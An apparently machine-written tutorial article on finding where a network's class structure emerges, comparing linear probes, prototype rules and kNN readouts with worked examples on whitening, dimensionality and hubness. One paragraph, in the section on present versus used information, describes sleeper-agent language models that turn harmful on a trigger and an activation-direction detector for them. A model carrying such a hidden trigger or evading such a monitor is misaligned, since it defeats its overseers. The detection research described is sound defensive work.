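# Linear probes, class-mean prototypes and nearest-neighbour readouts: finding where a network's class structure emerges

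## What it means for a layer to hold class structure

An artificial neural network performs simple arithmetic in a series of layers. The first layer takes the raw input, each later layer takes the output of the one before it, and the last layer gives the answer. The arithmetic depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until the answers are mostly right. Nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute, so researchers have to find out after training.

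The usual way to find where a classification network separates its classes is to fit a very simple classifier to each layer's output and measure how well it performs. Several simple classifiers can be used, but they respond to different arrangements of the data and can place the separation at different layers of the same network.

### A small network that reads digits

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use a small example. Their network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images labelled 0 to 9. It has two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The network outputs a score for each digit.

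An MNIST image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it enters the network as 784 brightness values. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. A layer's activations, listed in a fixed order, form a vector that is the network's representation of the image at that layer. A vector of 500 numbers is also a point in a 500-dimensional space, so ten thousand images give a cloud of ten thousand points at every layer. If we colour each point by its digit, we can study where in the network the classes separate by comparing how the colours are arranged in each layer's cloud.

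To study the clouds, researchers run a labelled dataset (inputs paired with the correct class) through the trained network and save the activations. These are called frozen activations because the network's weights stay fixed throughout, and fitting a readout to them doesn't change the network. Alain and Bengio compared their classifiers to thermometers, placed at many points to measure temperature without affecting it.

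The labels can differ from the ones the network was trained on. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of testing the layers of a network trained to judge sentiment for parts of speech. He also notes that the score depends on the added classifier and the labelled dataset as well as the network. A plot that presents the score as a property of "layer 7" can obscure this.

### Three things "separated" can mean

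When people say that the 3s and the 8s are separated at some layer, they may mean that a flat boundary divides them. The boundary is a straight line if the layer has two activations, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane if it has more. *Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) defines two sets of points as linearly separable in this sense if their convex hulls do not intersect. A convex hull is the shape a tight wrapping would take around the points. Real classes usually overlap a little, so researchers report the share of points that fall on the correct side of the boundary.

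Holding class structure can also mean that each class gathers around its own mean. For example, the representations of individual images of 3s and 8s would sit close to their own class's average compared with the distance between the two averages. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed an extreme form of this across three architectures and seven datasets. When training continued after the networks had stopped making errors on their training examples, the last-layer activations of each class shrank towards the class mean. The network's decisions then matched those made by picking the class with the nearest mean.

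Or they may mean that a point's nearest neighbours mostly share its label. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) measures this as the neighbourhood overlap with the labels, which is the fraction of a point's *k* nearest neighbours that belong to its class, averaged over all points. The overlap would be about 0.1 if ten equally common digit classes were scattered at random, and it is 1 when all *k* neighbours of every point share that point's class.

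A layer can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If a layer has only two activations, each image can be plotted as a point on a plane. Suppose the 3s form a dense ring and the 8s form a larger, equally dense ring around it with the same centre. Each point's nearest neighbours then lie on its own ring and share its label, but no straight line separates the 3s from the 8s, and the two class means coincide. Ben-Shaul and Dekel use rings and spirals of this kind as test data because a smooth curve separates the classes completely while a linear classifier fails.

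The dots could instead form two parallel rows, one for each class. The rows are a millimetre apart, each has 21 dots at 5-millimetre intervals, and the upper row is shifted 20 millimetres to the right. A straight line between the rows separates the classes perfectly. But 34 of the 42 dots have a nearest neighbour from the other class, directly across the gap, and 16 of them are closer to the other class's mean than to their own.

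Trained networks show such mismatches too. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) compares a linear classifier with one that can draw curved boundaries, using networks for particle-detector data. The curved boundary added little on one nuclear physics task but clearly more on another, especially after training, so part of the class structure in the second task was not linearly separable. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies TabPFN-3, a 24-layer model that classifies rows of tables. A linear classifier could read the classes well by layer 2, but the gap between competing class means widened mainly near the output.

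The methods can also agree. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examines whether the internal states of nine language models separate correct from incorrect answers. Nearest neighbours, distance to class means and several other methods all scored within 0.02 of the linear classifier on AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Any sensible method can detect the difference between classes that differ only in their means, and the two classes here differ mostly in that way.

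### Readouts and the accuracy-by-layer curve

A readout is a simple classifier applied to frozen representations, and each sense of separation has a matching readout. A linear probe learns the flat boundaries that best divide the classes. A prototype rule computes the mean of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearest mean. A kNN readout finds the *k* stored points closest to a new point and takes a vote among their labels.

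To compare layers, researchers fit the readout at each layer on some of the labelled inputs and measure its accuracy on others. Plotting accuracy against depth gives the accuracy-by-layer curve. Alain and Bengio drew such curves with linear probes for the digit network and for ResNet-50, a much larger network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In ResNet-50, the probe's accuracy was about 1% on the input pixels, 24% after seven of the sixteen blocks, 49% after thirteen and 69% after the last.

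In the trained digit network the error also fell at nearly every step. More surprisingly, it fell from 8% to 2% in the *untrained* digit network, whose weights were still random. Falling error therefore doesn't by itself show that the network has learned anything, and it is useful to compare the curve with that of an untrained copy.

### Four kinds of network

The digit reader and ResNet-50 are both convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, so an early activation depends only on a small region. Each layer outputs a stack of maps, one for each filter. The last block of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 positions, or about 100,000 numbers. Alain and Bengio pooled each map into a single number before fitting their probe.

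A vision transformer has much less of this locality built in. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and turned each patch into a vector, called a token. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, and in each block an operation called attention lets every token use information from every other, however far apart they are in the image. The model also has a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose state after the last block represents the whole image. Some later vision models have no class token, so Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, averaged the patch tokens in all the models they compared.

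Most language models are also transformers. Their tokens are words or pieces of words, and many of these models learn by predicting the next token. Each layer holds one vector per token, so a researcher who wants one vector per sentence has to pick one or combine them. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the final token's vector and fits a linear classifier at each layer, while Odonnat and colleagues again average the token vectors. Researchers usually choose the classes themselves instead of taking them from the model's training. *Psychological Concept Neurons* uses the Big Five personality traits.

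The tabular models work differently from all of these. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes them as taking a whole table as input, with labels on some rows (the context rows) but not others (the query rows), and predicting the missing labels without changing their weights. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the model first compresses each row into one vector. The query rows then attend to the context rows, and the final step averages the context labels, weighted by learned similarity, which is a soft version of a nearest-neighbour vote.

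The handwritten digits also fit this format, with one image per row and one pixel per column. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 classified 22.5% of digits correctly from one labelled example of each digit and 98.6% from 2,000 of each. Its representation of a query row depends on the labelled rows supplied with it, which matters for any layerwise study. The digit network, in normal use, gives an image the same representation whatever else is in the dataset.

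### Why the layer matters

Much of the interest is practical. People often train a small classifier for a new task on the representations of a large, frozen pretrained network, and they need to know which layer to use. They have traditionally used the last layer, which is often a poor choice. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 32 tasks and found that some intermediate layer beat the last in nearly every task, with average improvements between 2% and 16%. Developers also have to choose a layer when they train a detector on a language model's activations to catch it inventing facts, and *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes criteria for making that choice automatically.

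If a network's useful structure is complete before the last layer, the remaining layers may be unnecessary. *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers* (2025) reports that cutting molecular encoders off at their best intermediate layer, then training the shortened networks further, improved results by 8.5% on average. But classes that are already readable early can become more readable in later layers. Gong and colleagues fitted a separate readout at each layer of TabPFN-3 and found that accuracy over 72 tasks rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at the last layer.

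Layerwise readouts can also expose a fault that final accuracy hides. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer digit network, deliberately too deep, with a shortcut connection around the first half. The network trained successfully, but probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

### Present, readable and used

A rising accuracy curve shows that information about the class becomes easier to read with depth, not that the network gains more of it. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, and a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, implies that such a step can lose information about the label but never add any. Any information the digit network's layers carry about whether an image shows a 3 is already in the image's 784 pixels. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw computer code.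 The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person on the savannah.

Neuroscientists make the same distinction. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* measures how much information a neuron's responses carry about an object and, separately, how much of that information a linear decoder can extract.

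How easily class structure can be read from a layer depends on the readout. If the 3s form a ring inside a ring of 8s, kNN can easily tell them apart, but a linear probe can't. A low score therefore shows only that this readout failed at this layer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) states that a successful probe is good evidence that information is present, while a failed probe is poor evidence that it is absent.

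A probe may easily read a distinction that later layers ignore, so its success does not show that the network *uses* the information. Belinkov points out that the probe is trained in a separate step from the network, and that this step takes no account of how the network reaches its own answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this limit of probing as settled in the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks from within, lists claims about use among those that probing alone cannot support.

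How much it matters whether a network uses the class information in a layer depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger in the input sets off harmful behaviour. Its builders averaged the model's activations over prompts in which it answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, did the same for "no", and took the difference between the two means as a direction. Measuring new activations along this direction identified the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99. Such a detector only needs the information to be readable. To claim that the model relies on the direction when it misbehaves, a researcher would have to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

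## The three readouts and the geometry each one detects

All three readouts use the representations of *n* labelled inputs at one layer. In the formulas below, *h* is a representation, *d* is its number of activations and *C* is the number of classes.

### How to compute each readout

A linear probe has a weight vector w_c and a single number b_c, called the bias, for each class c. The score of class c for a representation h is

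w_c · h + b_c

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Multiclass logistic regression, the usual fitting method, turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c(h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

It then searches for the weights and biases that minimise

−Σ_i log p(true class of example i) + (λ/2) Σ_c ‖w_c‖²

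The first term, the log loss, is small when the true classes get high probabilities. The second, the L2 penalty, grows with the squared length of the weight vectors, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the optimization may never converge. If flat boundaries separate the classes perfectly, doubling every weight and bias makes each correct prediction more confident, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow.

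In their study of tabular models, Biloš and colleagues fitted one probe of this kind for each dataset, layer and random seed. They set λ to 1 and used L-BFGS, a standard iterative optimiser, allowing up to 2,000 steps so that it would converge. They trained each probe on 80% of the labelled context rows and measured its accuracy on the other 20%.

The prototype rule needs no search. Its only fitted quantities are the class means μ_c, and it assigns h to the class with the smallest distance

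‖h − μ_c‖

*On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) applies this formula at every layer, with new means each time.

A kNN readout has nothing to fit. It only stores the *n* labelled representations for the vote among the *k* closest. "Closest" can refer to Euclidean distance, ‖h − h_i‖, or to cosine distance,

1 − (h · h_i) / (‖h‖ ‖h_i‖)

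which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. If every vector has length 1, the two distances rank neighbours identically, because then ‖h − h_i‖² = 2 − 2 h · h_i.

A nearest-neighbour readout can give closer neighbours more weight in the vote. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026), which trains image encoders, scales each representation to length 1 and weights each neighbour's vote by exp(cosine similarity/0.07). A neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 then counts exp(0.1/0.07) ≈ 4.2 times as much as one at 0.8.

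Prototypes have a cosine version too. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) scale each class mean to length 1 and pick the class whose scaled mean has the largest dot product with h. This is also the class whose mean makes the smallest angle with h, because the length of h multiplies every dot product by the same factor.

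### The prototype rule as a restricted linear classifier

The Euclidean prototype rule looks like a different kind of method from the linear probe, but it is a linear classifier with its weights fixed in advance. To see this, expand the squared distance:

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 μ_c · h + ‖μ_c‖²

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class is nearest. Dropping it and multiplying the rest by −½ turns the smallest distance into the largest score:

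μ_c · h − ½ ‖μ_c‖²

This is the linear probe's formula with w_c = μ_c and b_c = −½ ‖μ_c‖². *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) gives the same derivation with both quantities doubled, which doesn't change any predictions. The argument doesn't depend on μ_c being a mean, and *From Link Prediction to Linear Community Detection* (2026) proves the result for any set of reference points.

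With two classes, the prototype rule's boundary is the flat surface that cuts the line between the two means in half at a right angle. A linear probe can tilt this surface or slide it towards either class, but the prototype rule can't. *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) points out that when one class is much more common than the others, a trained linear classifier can favour it by lengthening its weight vector. The restriction prevents this in the prototype rule, because a longer weight vector also brings a more negative bias, which cancels the gain.

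The prototype rule is a linear classifier, so the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a dataset can't make more errors than the prototype rule does on the same data. But logistic regression minimises log loss rather than the number of errors, so a logistic probe could in principle be less accurate than the prototypes even on the examples used to fit it, though this is unusual.

The guarantee does not hold on held-out data, because a probe can fit accidents of the sample. With 500 activations per image, a flat boundary can reproduce *any* two-class labelling of 501 images, including a random one, unless the points happen to be arranged in some special way. Avidan and colleagues therefore call held-out examples essential for linear readouts. Prototypes are much less prone to this problem. With shuffled labels or random representations, they score near chance even on the examples used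 to compute the means, provided there are enough examples.

A probe can be less accurate than prototypes even when its boundary has the right general shape. Suppose the classes are equally common and each is a round Gaussian cloud (normally distributed points with the same spread in every direction). The best boundary then lies halfway between the true means. The prototype rule only has to estimate those means, but a probe has to learn from the sample that no other direction separates the classes better.

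The L2 penalty connects the two methods. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the weights satisfy

λ w_c = Σ_i (1 if example i belongs to c, otherwise 0, minus p_c(h_i)) h_i

If the penalty λ is very large, the weights are tiny and every probability is close to 1/C. With equally common classes, the right-hand side then becomes (n/C)(μ_c − μ̄), where μ̄ is the mean of all the points. Each class's weights point from the overall mean to the class mean, and with two classes the boundary is the same as the prototype rule's. A heavily penalised probe is therefore close to a prototype rule, and lowering the penalty lets it differ more from one.

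How flexible a readout should be depends on the shape of the classes. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) analyses a ridge classifier, a linear classifier trained with squared-error loss and an L2 penalty. When the noise has a similar spread in all directions, the classifier's error keeps falling as the penalty grows, and class averaging is the best of the methods compared. When the spread is much larger in one direction, using no penalty is sometimes best. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier finding that an infinite penalty is optimal at every sample size for two equally common Gaussian clouds. For more than two classes, *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) proves that no method can beat averaging in the high-dimensional limit if the classes are equally common, the noise has equal spread in all directions,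 and the class means have equal length and are at right angles.

The probe usually outperforms class-mean prototypes on real representations, by varying amounts. Avidan and colleagues trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on 90% of their data, computed class means from the same 90% and tested both on the rest. The average gap was 4.7 percentage points for vision models, 6.3 for language models that predict the next word and 12.1 for language models that fill in a masked word using the words on both sides. They leave open what extra structure the linear classifier uses in the last group. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) reports a gap of only 1.8 points for an image network trained without labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the probe scored 80.1% and cosine prototypes scored 78.3%.

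### Stretched classes and whitening

The gap between the two methods can be large when the classes are not round. Suppose a layer has two activations and two equally common Gaussian classes, with means at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each class the activations are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The classes form long, flat clouds that overlap heavily in the first activation but hardly at all in the second.

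For any linear rule here, the score of a point from the first class has a normal distribution, and the point is classified correctly if its score is above zero. The accuracy is therefore Φ(mean of the score / standard deviation of the score), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, use the same ratio to calculate the error of linear rules on Gaussian classes.

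The prototype boundary is halfway between the means, so the rule predicts the first class when h₁ + h₂ > 0. For that class:

- mean of h₁ + h₂: 1 + 1 = 2
- variance: 3² + 0.5² = 9.25, so the standard deviation is 3.04
- accuracy: Φ(2/3.04) = Φ(0.658) ≈ 74.5%

The best linear rule divides each activation's weight by its variance, giving weights of 1/9 and 1/0.25 = 4:

- mean of h₁/9 + 4h₂: 0.111 + 4 = 4.111
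- variance: (1/9)² × 9 + 4² × 0.25 = 4.111, so the standard deviation is 2.028
- accuracy: Φ(4.111/2.028) = Φ(2.028) ≈ 97.9%

For example, the prototype rule misclassifies (−3, 1.2), a point from the first class, because it is 4.0 from its own class's mean and 3.0 from the other's. The point is fairly typical of its class, since its first coordinate is only 1.3 standard deviations from the class mean. The best linear rule gives it a score of −0.33 + 4.8, which is well above zero, so it classifies the point correctly. With plenty of stored points and a large enough *k*, a kNN readout would also come close to 97.9% accuracy, because the two classes occupy mostly separate strips of the plane.

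We can repair the prototype rule by changing the coordinates first. Let S be the shared within-class covariance, the matrix that records how the points vary around their own class means, averaged over the classes. Whitening multiplies every representation by a matrix W chosen so that WᵀW = S⁻¹. Afterwards the average class cloud is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In the new coordinates, the squared distance to a class mean is

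‖Wh − Wμ_c‖² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Expanding it as before, and dropping the part that is the same for all classes, leaves the score

μ_cᵀ S⁻¹ h − ½ μ_cᵀ S⁻¹ μ_c

This is linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a shared covariance, then picks the most probable class. If some classes are more common than others, the full method also adds the logarithm of each class's frequency. In the example, S⁻¹ has 1/9 and 4 on its diagonal, which gives the best rule above. So if plain prototypes do badly at some layer and whitened prototypes do well, the class means differ, but within-class variability in other directions obscures the difference.

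Whitening requires many examples to estimate S well. For 500 activations, S has 125,250 distinct entries. When there are more activations than examples, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the method fails. Fan and Fan describe a simpler alternative, the independence rule, which keeps only the diagonal of S and so divides each activation by its standard deviation. They cite earlier work in which this rule greatly outperformed the full method when there were many variables.

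The example also shows that how well prototypes work depends on how much of the within-class variability lies along the lines between class means, not only on its total amount. Avidan and colleagues demonstrated this on a large vision model, DINOv3, with the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. They rotated each class's cloud at random around its own mean, which kept its size and mean but changed the directions in which it spread. The accuracy of cosine prototypes rose from 85.5% to 100%. The original clouds were spread disproportionately towards the means of their own and competing classes, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random rotation almost always leaves little of the spread in those directions.

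### Classes made of several clusters

Prototypes and linear probes can both fail when a class has more than one centre. For example, suppose four tight, equally large clusters sit at the corners of a square, with class A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This labelling is called exclusive-or because a point belongs to B when exactly one of its two activations is positive.

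Both class means are at (0, 0), so every point is equally far from both and the prototype rule cannot classify it. In a real sample the means would differ slightly by chance, and the boundary would be an arbitrary line passing very close to the centre of the square. Any such line puts one cluster of each class on the right side and the other on the wrong side, so the accuracy is 50%.

A line that cuts off one corner does better. The rule "predict A if h₁ + h₂ > 1" misclassifies only the cluster at (−1, −1), for an accuracy of 75%. No line separates the classes perfectly. The two A clusters require w · (1, 1) + b > 0 and w · (−1, −1) + b > 0, which add up to 2b > 0, but the two B clusters likewise require 2b < 0.

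A logistic probe would not normally find even the 75% line. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for removing a concept from representations, proves that if all class means are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected log loss than the best constant predictor. The same holds for any other convex loss, meaning one where the loss at an average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. With such a loss, replacing every point with its class mean cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss, and if the means coincide, the predictor then gives every point the same score.

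For the square, a constant prediction of 50% for each class has a log loss of ln 2 = 0.693 per point. With h₁ + h₂ − 1 as the score for A, the three correctly classified clusters each have a loss of 0.313, but the fourth has a score of −3, a confident mistake with a loss of 3.049. The average is (3 × 0.313 + 3.049)/4 = 0.997, which is worse than the constant prediction, so the fitted weights end up near zero and accuracy is near chance. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) makes the general point that a guarantee about log loss does not directly carry over to accuracy. A probe score of 50% at some layer therefore means that fitting by log loss found no useful line, although one may exist.

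*LEACE* also proves the converse, that if no linear predictor beats a constant on log loss, the class means must be equal. Linear probes and prototypes therefore both depend on some difference between the class means, but they vary in how large it must be relative to the other variation in the layer.

A kNN readout classifies the four clusters easily. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions, two points in the same cluster are typically about √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2 apart, while points in neighbouring clusters are about 2 apart. Unless *k* is larger than the number of stored points in a cluster, practically all the neighbours have the right label and accuracy is close to 100%.

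### What each readout ignores

As these examples suggest, the readouts differ in which changes to a representation affect them. Suppose we replace every h by Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. This map can stretch some directions and squash others, but an unpenalised linear probe can undo it exactly. If the probe had weights w and bias b before the change, the weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and bias b − (Aᵀ)⁻¹w · t give the same scores afterwards. The best achievable loss and the accuracy of the fitted probe are therefore unchanged.

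Prototypes and kNN depend on distances, which most such maps distort. A map that only rotates, reflects, shifts or uniformly scales the points multiplies every distance by the same factor, so the nearest mean or neighbour stays the same. Other maps can change which one is nearest.

| Readout | Shift | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Stretching some directions more than others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
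| Linear probe without penalty | same | same | same | same |
| Linear probe with L2 penalty on the weights | same | same | can change | can change |
| Prototypes after whitening | same | same | same | same |
| Euclidean prototypes and kNN | same | same | same | can change |
| Cosine prototypes and kNN | can change | same | same | can change |

The penalty in the second row breaks the invariance because it depends on the length of the weights. If we divide one activation by 1,000, the probe needs a weight 1,000 times as large to give it the same influence, and the penalty on that weight becomes a million times as large. A weakness of cosine distance, shown in the last row, is that shifting all the activations can change it. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine similarity of 1, but if we subtract 2 from every activation, they become (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with a similarity of −1.

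Rescaling alone can have a large effect on the prototype rule's accuracy. In the example with the stretched classes, we can divide each activation by its overall standard deviation, ignoring the labels. The overall variances are 9 + 1 = 10 and 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the prototype rule's weights in the original coordinates become 1/10 and 1/1.25 = 0.8. The score then has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01 × 9 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.25, which gives an accuracy of Φ(0.9/0.5) = Φ(1.8) ≈ 96.4%. Rescaling raises the prototype rule's accuracy by 22 points and leaves the best linear rule's accuracy at 97.9%.

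A high score from an unpenalised probe therefore does not show that the classes are prominent in a layer, because they may differ only along a direction that accounts for a tiny part of the activity. Prototype and kNN scores do depend on prominence, but they also depend on units that may be arbitrary, so the choice of scaling matters when comparing layers.

Prototypes also capture only the mean of each class, so splitting a class into two clusters on opposite sides of that mean leaves its prototype where it was. The kNN readout depends only on each point's nearest neighbours. In the exclusive-or example, moving the four clusters anywhere, even to positions where a line separates the classes, would not change the kNN accuracy as long as they stayed well apart.

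### Distances in many dimensions

kNN has performed well so far, but these examples had only two activations, and distances behave differently when there are hundreds. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random Gaussian points. In 300 dimensions, none was below 20 and most were around 25.

The squared distance between two points is a sum over all the coordinates. If each coordinate is independent with a standard deviation of 1, it adds 2 on average, so in 300 dimensions the squared distance averages 600 and the distance is about √600 = 24.5. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 1, roughly the same as in three dimensions, where the average distance is 2.3. As dimensions are added, distances grow but their spread doesn't, so they become nearly equal relative to their size, an effect called distance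 concentration. Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise can change which one it is.

As an example, suppose a layer has one informative activation and 200 noisy ones. The informative activation has a mean of 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 200 have a mean of 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 3. We have 50,000 labelled examples of each class.

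The best linear rule uses only the informative activation and has an accuracy of Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2) ≈ 97.7%. With 100,000 examples and only 201 weights to learn, a well-fitted logistic probe comes very close to this. The prototype rule does slightly worse because the estimated means also differ a little in the noisy activations. Each of these accidental differences has a variance of 2 × 9/50,000 = 0.00036. When the rule scores a new point:

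- the informative activation contributes a mean of 2 and a variance of (2 × 0.5)² = 1
- the noisy activations contribute a variance of 200 × 0.00036 × 9 = 0.648
- accuracy: Φ(2/√1.648) = Φ(1.558) ≈ 94%

For kNN, each noisy activation adds to the squared distance between two points an amount with a mean of 2 × 9 = 18 and a variance of 2 × 18² = 648. Over 200 activations, the noise adds 3,600 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 648) = 360. Belonging to different classes adds only 2² = 4.

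Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, give a formula for how often the right neighbour still wins under such noise. Take a query point and two candidates, one of which is truly closer. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in *d* dimensions, the truly closer candidate also appears closer with a probability of roughly

Φ(gap / √(12 d σ⁴))

where the gap is the difference between the two true squared distances. Here that is Φ(4/√(12 × 200 × 81)) = Φ(4/441) ≈ 50.4%, almost a coin toss. The nearest of 100,000 stored points comes from the extreme low end of the distribution, where a small advantage counts for more. Even so, it has the right label only about 52% of the time, and a vote among five neighbours reaches about 53%.

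Prototypes avoid this problem by averaging away the noise before measuring any distance, but this works only with enough examples. With 100 examples per class instead of 50,000, the chance difference between the class means has a variance of 0.18 in each noisy activation, and the 200 noisy activations together add 200 × 0.18 × 9 = 324 to the variance of the score. Accuracy drops to Φ(2/√325) ≈ 54%, about as poor as kNN. Fan and Fan call this noise accumulation. They prove that when there are many more variables than examples, the independence rule may do no better than guessing even on classes that could be separated perfectly, although each individual mean is estimated accurately.

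Neighbours can remain informative even when distances concentrate, as Vandaele and colleagues emphasise. In their analysis, neighbours become reliable if the gap grows faster than the square root of the number of dimensions, even when noise makes up most of every distance, and random if it grows more slowly. Suppose 50 of 200 activations, all with a standard deviation of 3, had class means of 1 and −1. The gap in squared distance would be 50 × 4 = 200, the truly closer of two candidates would appear closer about 67% of the time, and the nearest of 100,000 points would be right much more often. We would therefore expect a low kNN score in a wide layer if the class difference occupies a few activations and the rest vary strongly for other reasons.

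### Hubs

High dimension has a second effect on kNN, called hubness. The k-occurrence of a stored point is the number of other points that have it among their *k* nearest neighbours. Its average is always *k*, since every point has *k* neighbours, but the distribution can be very uneven. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, drew 20,000 points from a Gaussian distribution and found that the k-occurrences were far more skewed in 32 dimensions than in 4. A few points, called hubs, were among the *k* nearest neighbours of very many others, while many, called antihubs, were among the *k* nearest neighbours of none.

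In high-dimensional Gaussian data, points near the centre keep turning up as neighbours whether or not they resemble the query. This follows from the formula for squared distance, ‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x · y, where x is the query and y is a stored point, both measured from the centre of the data. In 300 dimensions with unit variances, ‖y‖² averages 300 with a standard deviation of 24.5, while 2x · y averages zero because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly at right angles. A stored point whose squared length is two standard deviations below average, at about 251, is closer than average to almost every query, by a mean of 49 units of squared distance. The term 2x · y also varies, with a standard deviation of about 35, but it favours different points for different queries.

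Hubness depends more on whether the data has a centre than on the number of dimensions. When Salvy and colleagues spread points evenly over the surface of a sphere, so that none was more central than another, hubness disappeared even in high dimensions. More generally, they trace it to uneven density, because a point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its denser side. Collecting more data doesn't remove hubness, because the distribution itself is uneven. They also found hubness in the representations, taken from large pretrained networks, that researchers commonly use to evaluate image generators.

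Hubs make a kNN readout less accurate because they vote on too many points. *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software package for measuring and reducing hubness, reports that hubs spread their class labels too widely and that the information in antihubs is lost. A hub that lies between two classes or has the wrong label can cause errors across the whole layer.

Switching to cosine distance may reduce hubness, but not reliably. *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023) cites evidence that hubness falls if the representations lie on a sphere and have a mean of zero. Scaling every vector to length 1 meets only the first condition, and Salvy and colleagues report that projecting real representations onto a sphere did not eliminate hubs. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) finds the same skew when a Gaussian kernel, another common measure of similarity, replaces distance. Methods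 that do reduce hubness typically rescale the distance between two points by how crowded their surroundings are, and comparisons that Salvy and colleagues cite found that this consistently raised nearest-neighbour accuracy. If such a correction sharply raises a layer's kNN score, the layer already had class structure that kNN was missing because of hubs.

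## Setting up a fair layer-by-layer comparison

A layer's score depends on how we scale its activations, how many labelled examples we use and which readout settings we choose. If any of these changes from layer to layer, the score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to class structure.

### Where to read, and which vector

Layer-by-layer comparisons usually use the block outputs. In a transformer, each block adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream, and the block's output is that vector after the addition. Reading every block gives the most detailed curve. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which probes a language model for signs that its answer is about to go off track, reads every fourth layer. This saves computing but can locate a change only to within four layers.

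Most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a vector's activations, divides them by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each one. We can read a block's output before or after this step. The divisor differs from input to input, so even an unpenalised probe can't always undo the normalisation, and the choice can affect all three readouts. Either choice is reasonable if it is the same at every site. Some software returns the last layer after the final normalisation and all earlier layers before it, which can put an artificial jump or drop at the end of the curve. *Elucidating the Role of Feature Normalization in IJEPA* (2025) reads the last layer of its image encoders without the final normalisation, because including it did not improve linear classification. Accuracy fell sharply at that layer, but for the same reason,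 the missing normalisation probably wasn't the cause.

Each input then needs a single vector. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) averages over all tokens, which works for any model but dilutes information found in only a few tokens. *From Behavior to Mechanism* takes the last token of the prompt. In that model each token can use only the tokens before it, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt before the answer begins. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, classify single words and take the last piece of each word. The choice can change where the curve peaks, so a careful study repeats the measurement with a second option.

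### One split for every layer and readout

All layers and readouts should share the same examples for fitting and the same examples for scoring. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) compares 49 representations and draws its examples and cross-validation folds once, before starting on the layers. (In cross-validation, each fold of the data takes a turn as the held-out part.)

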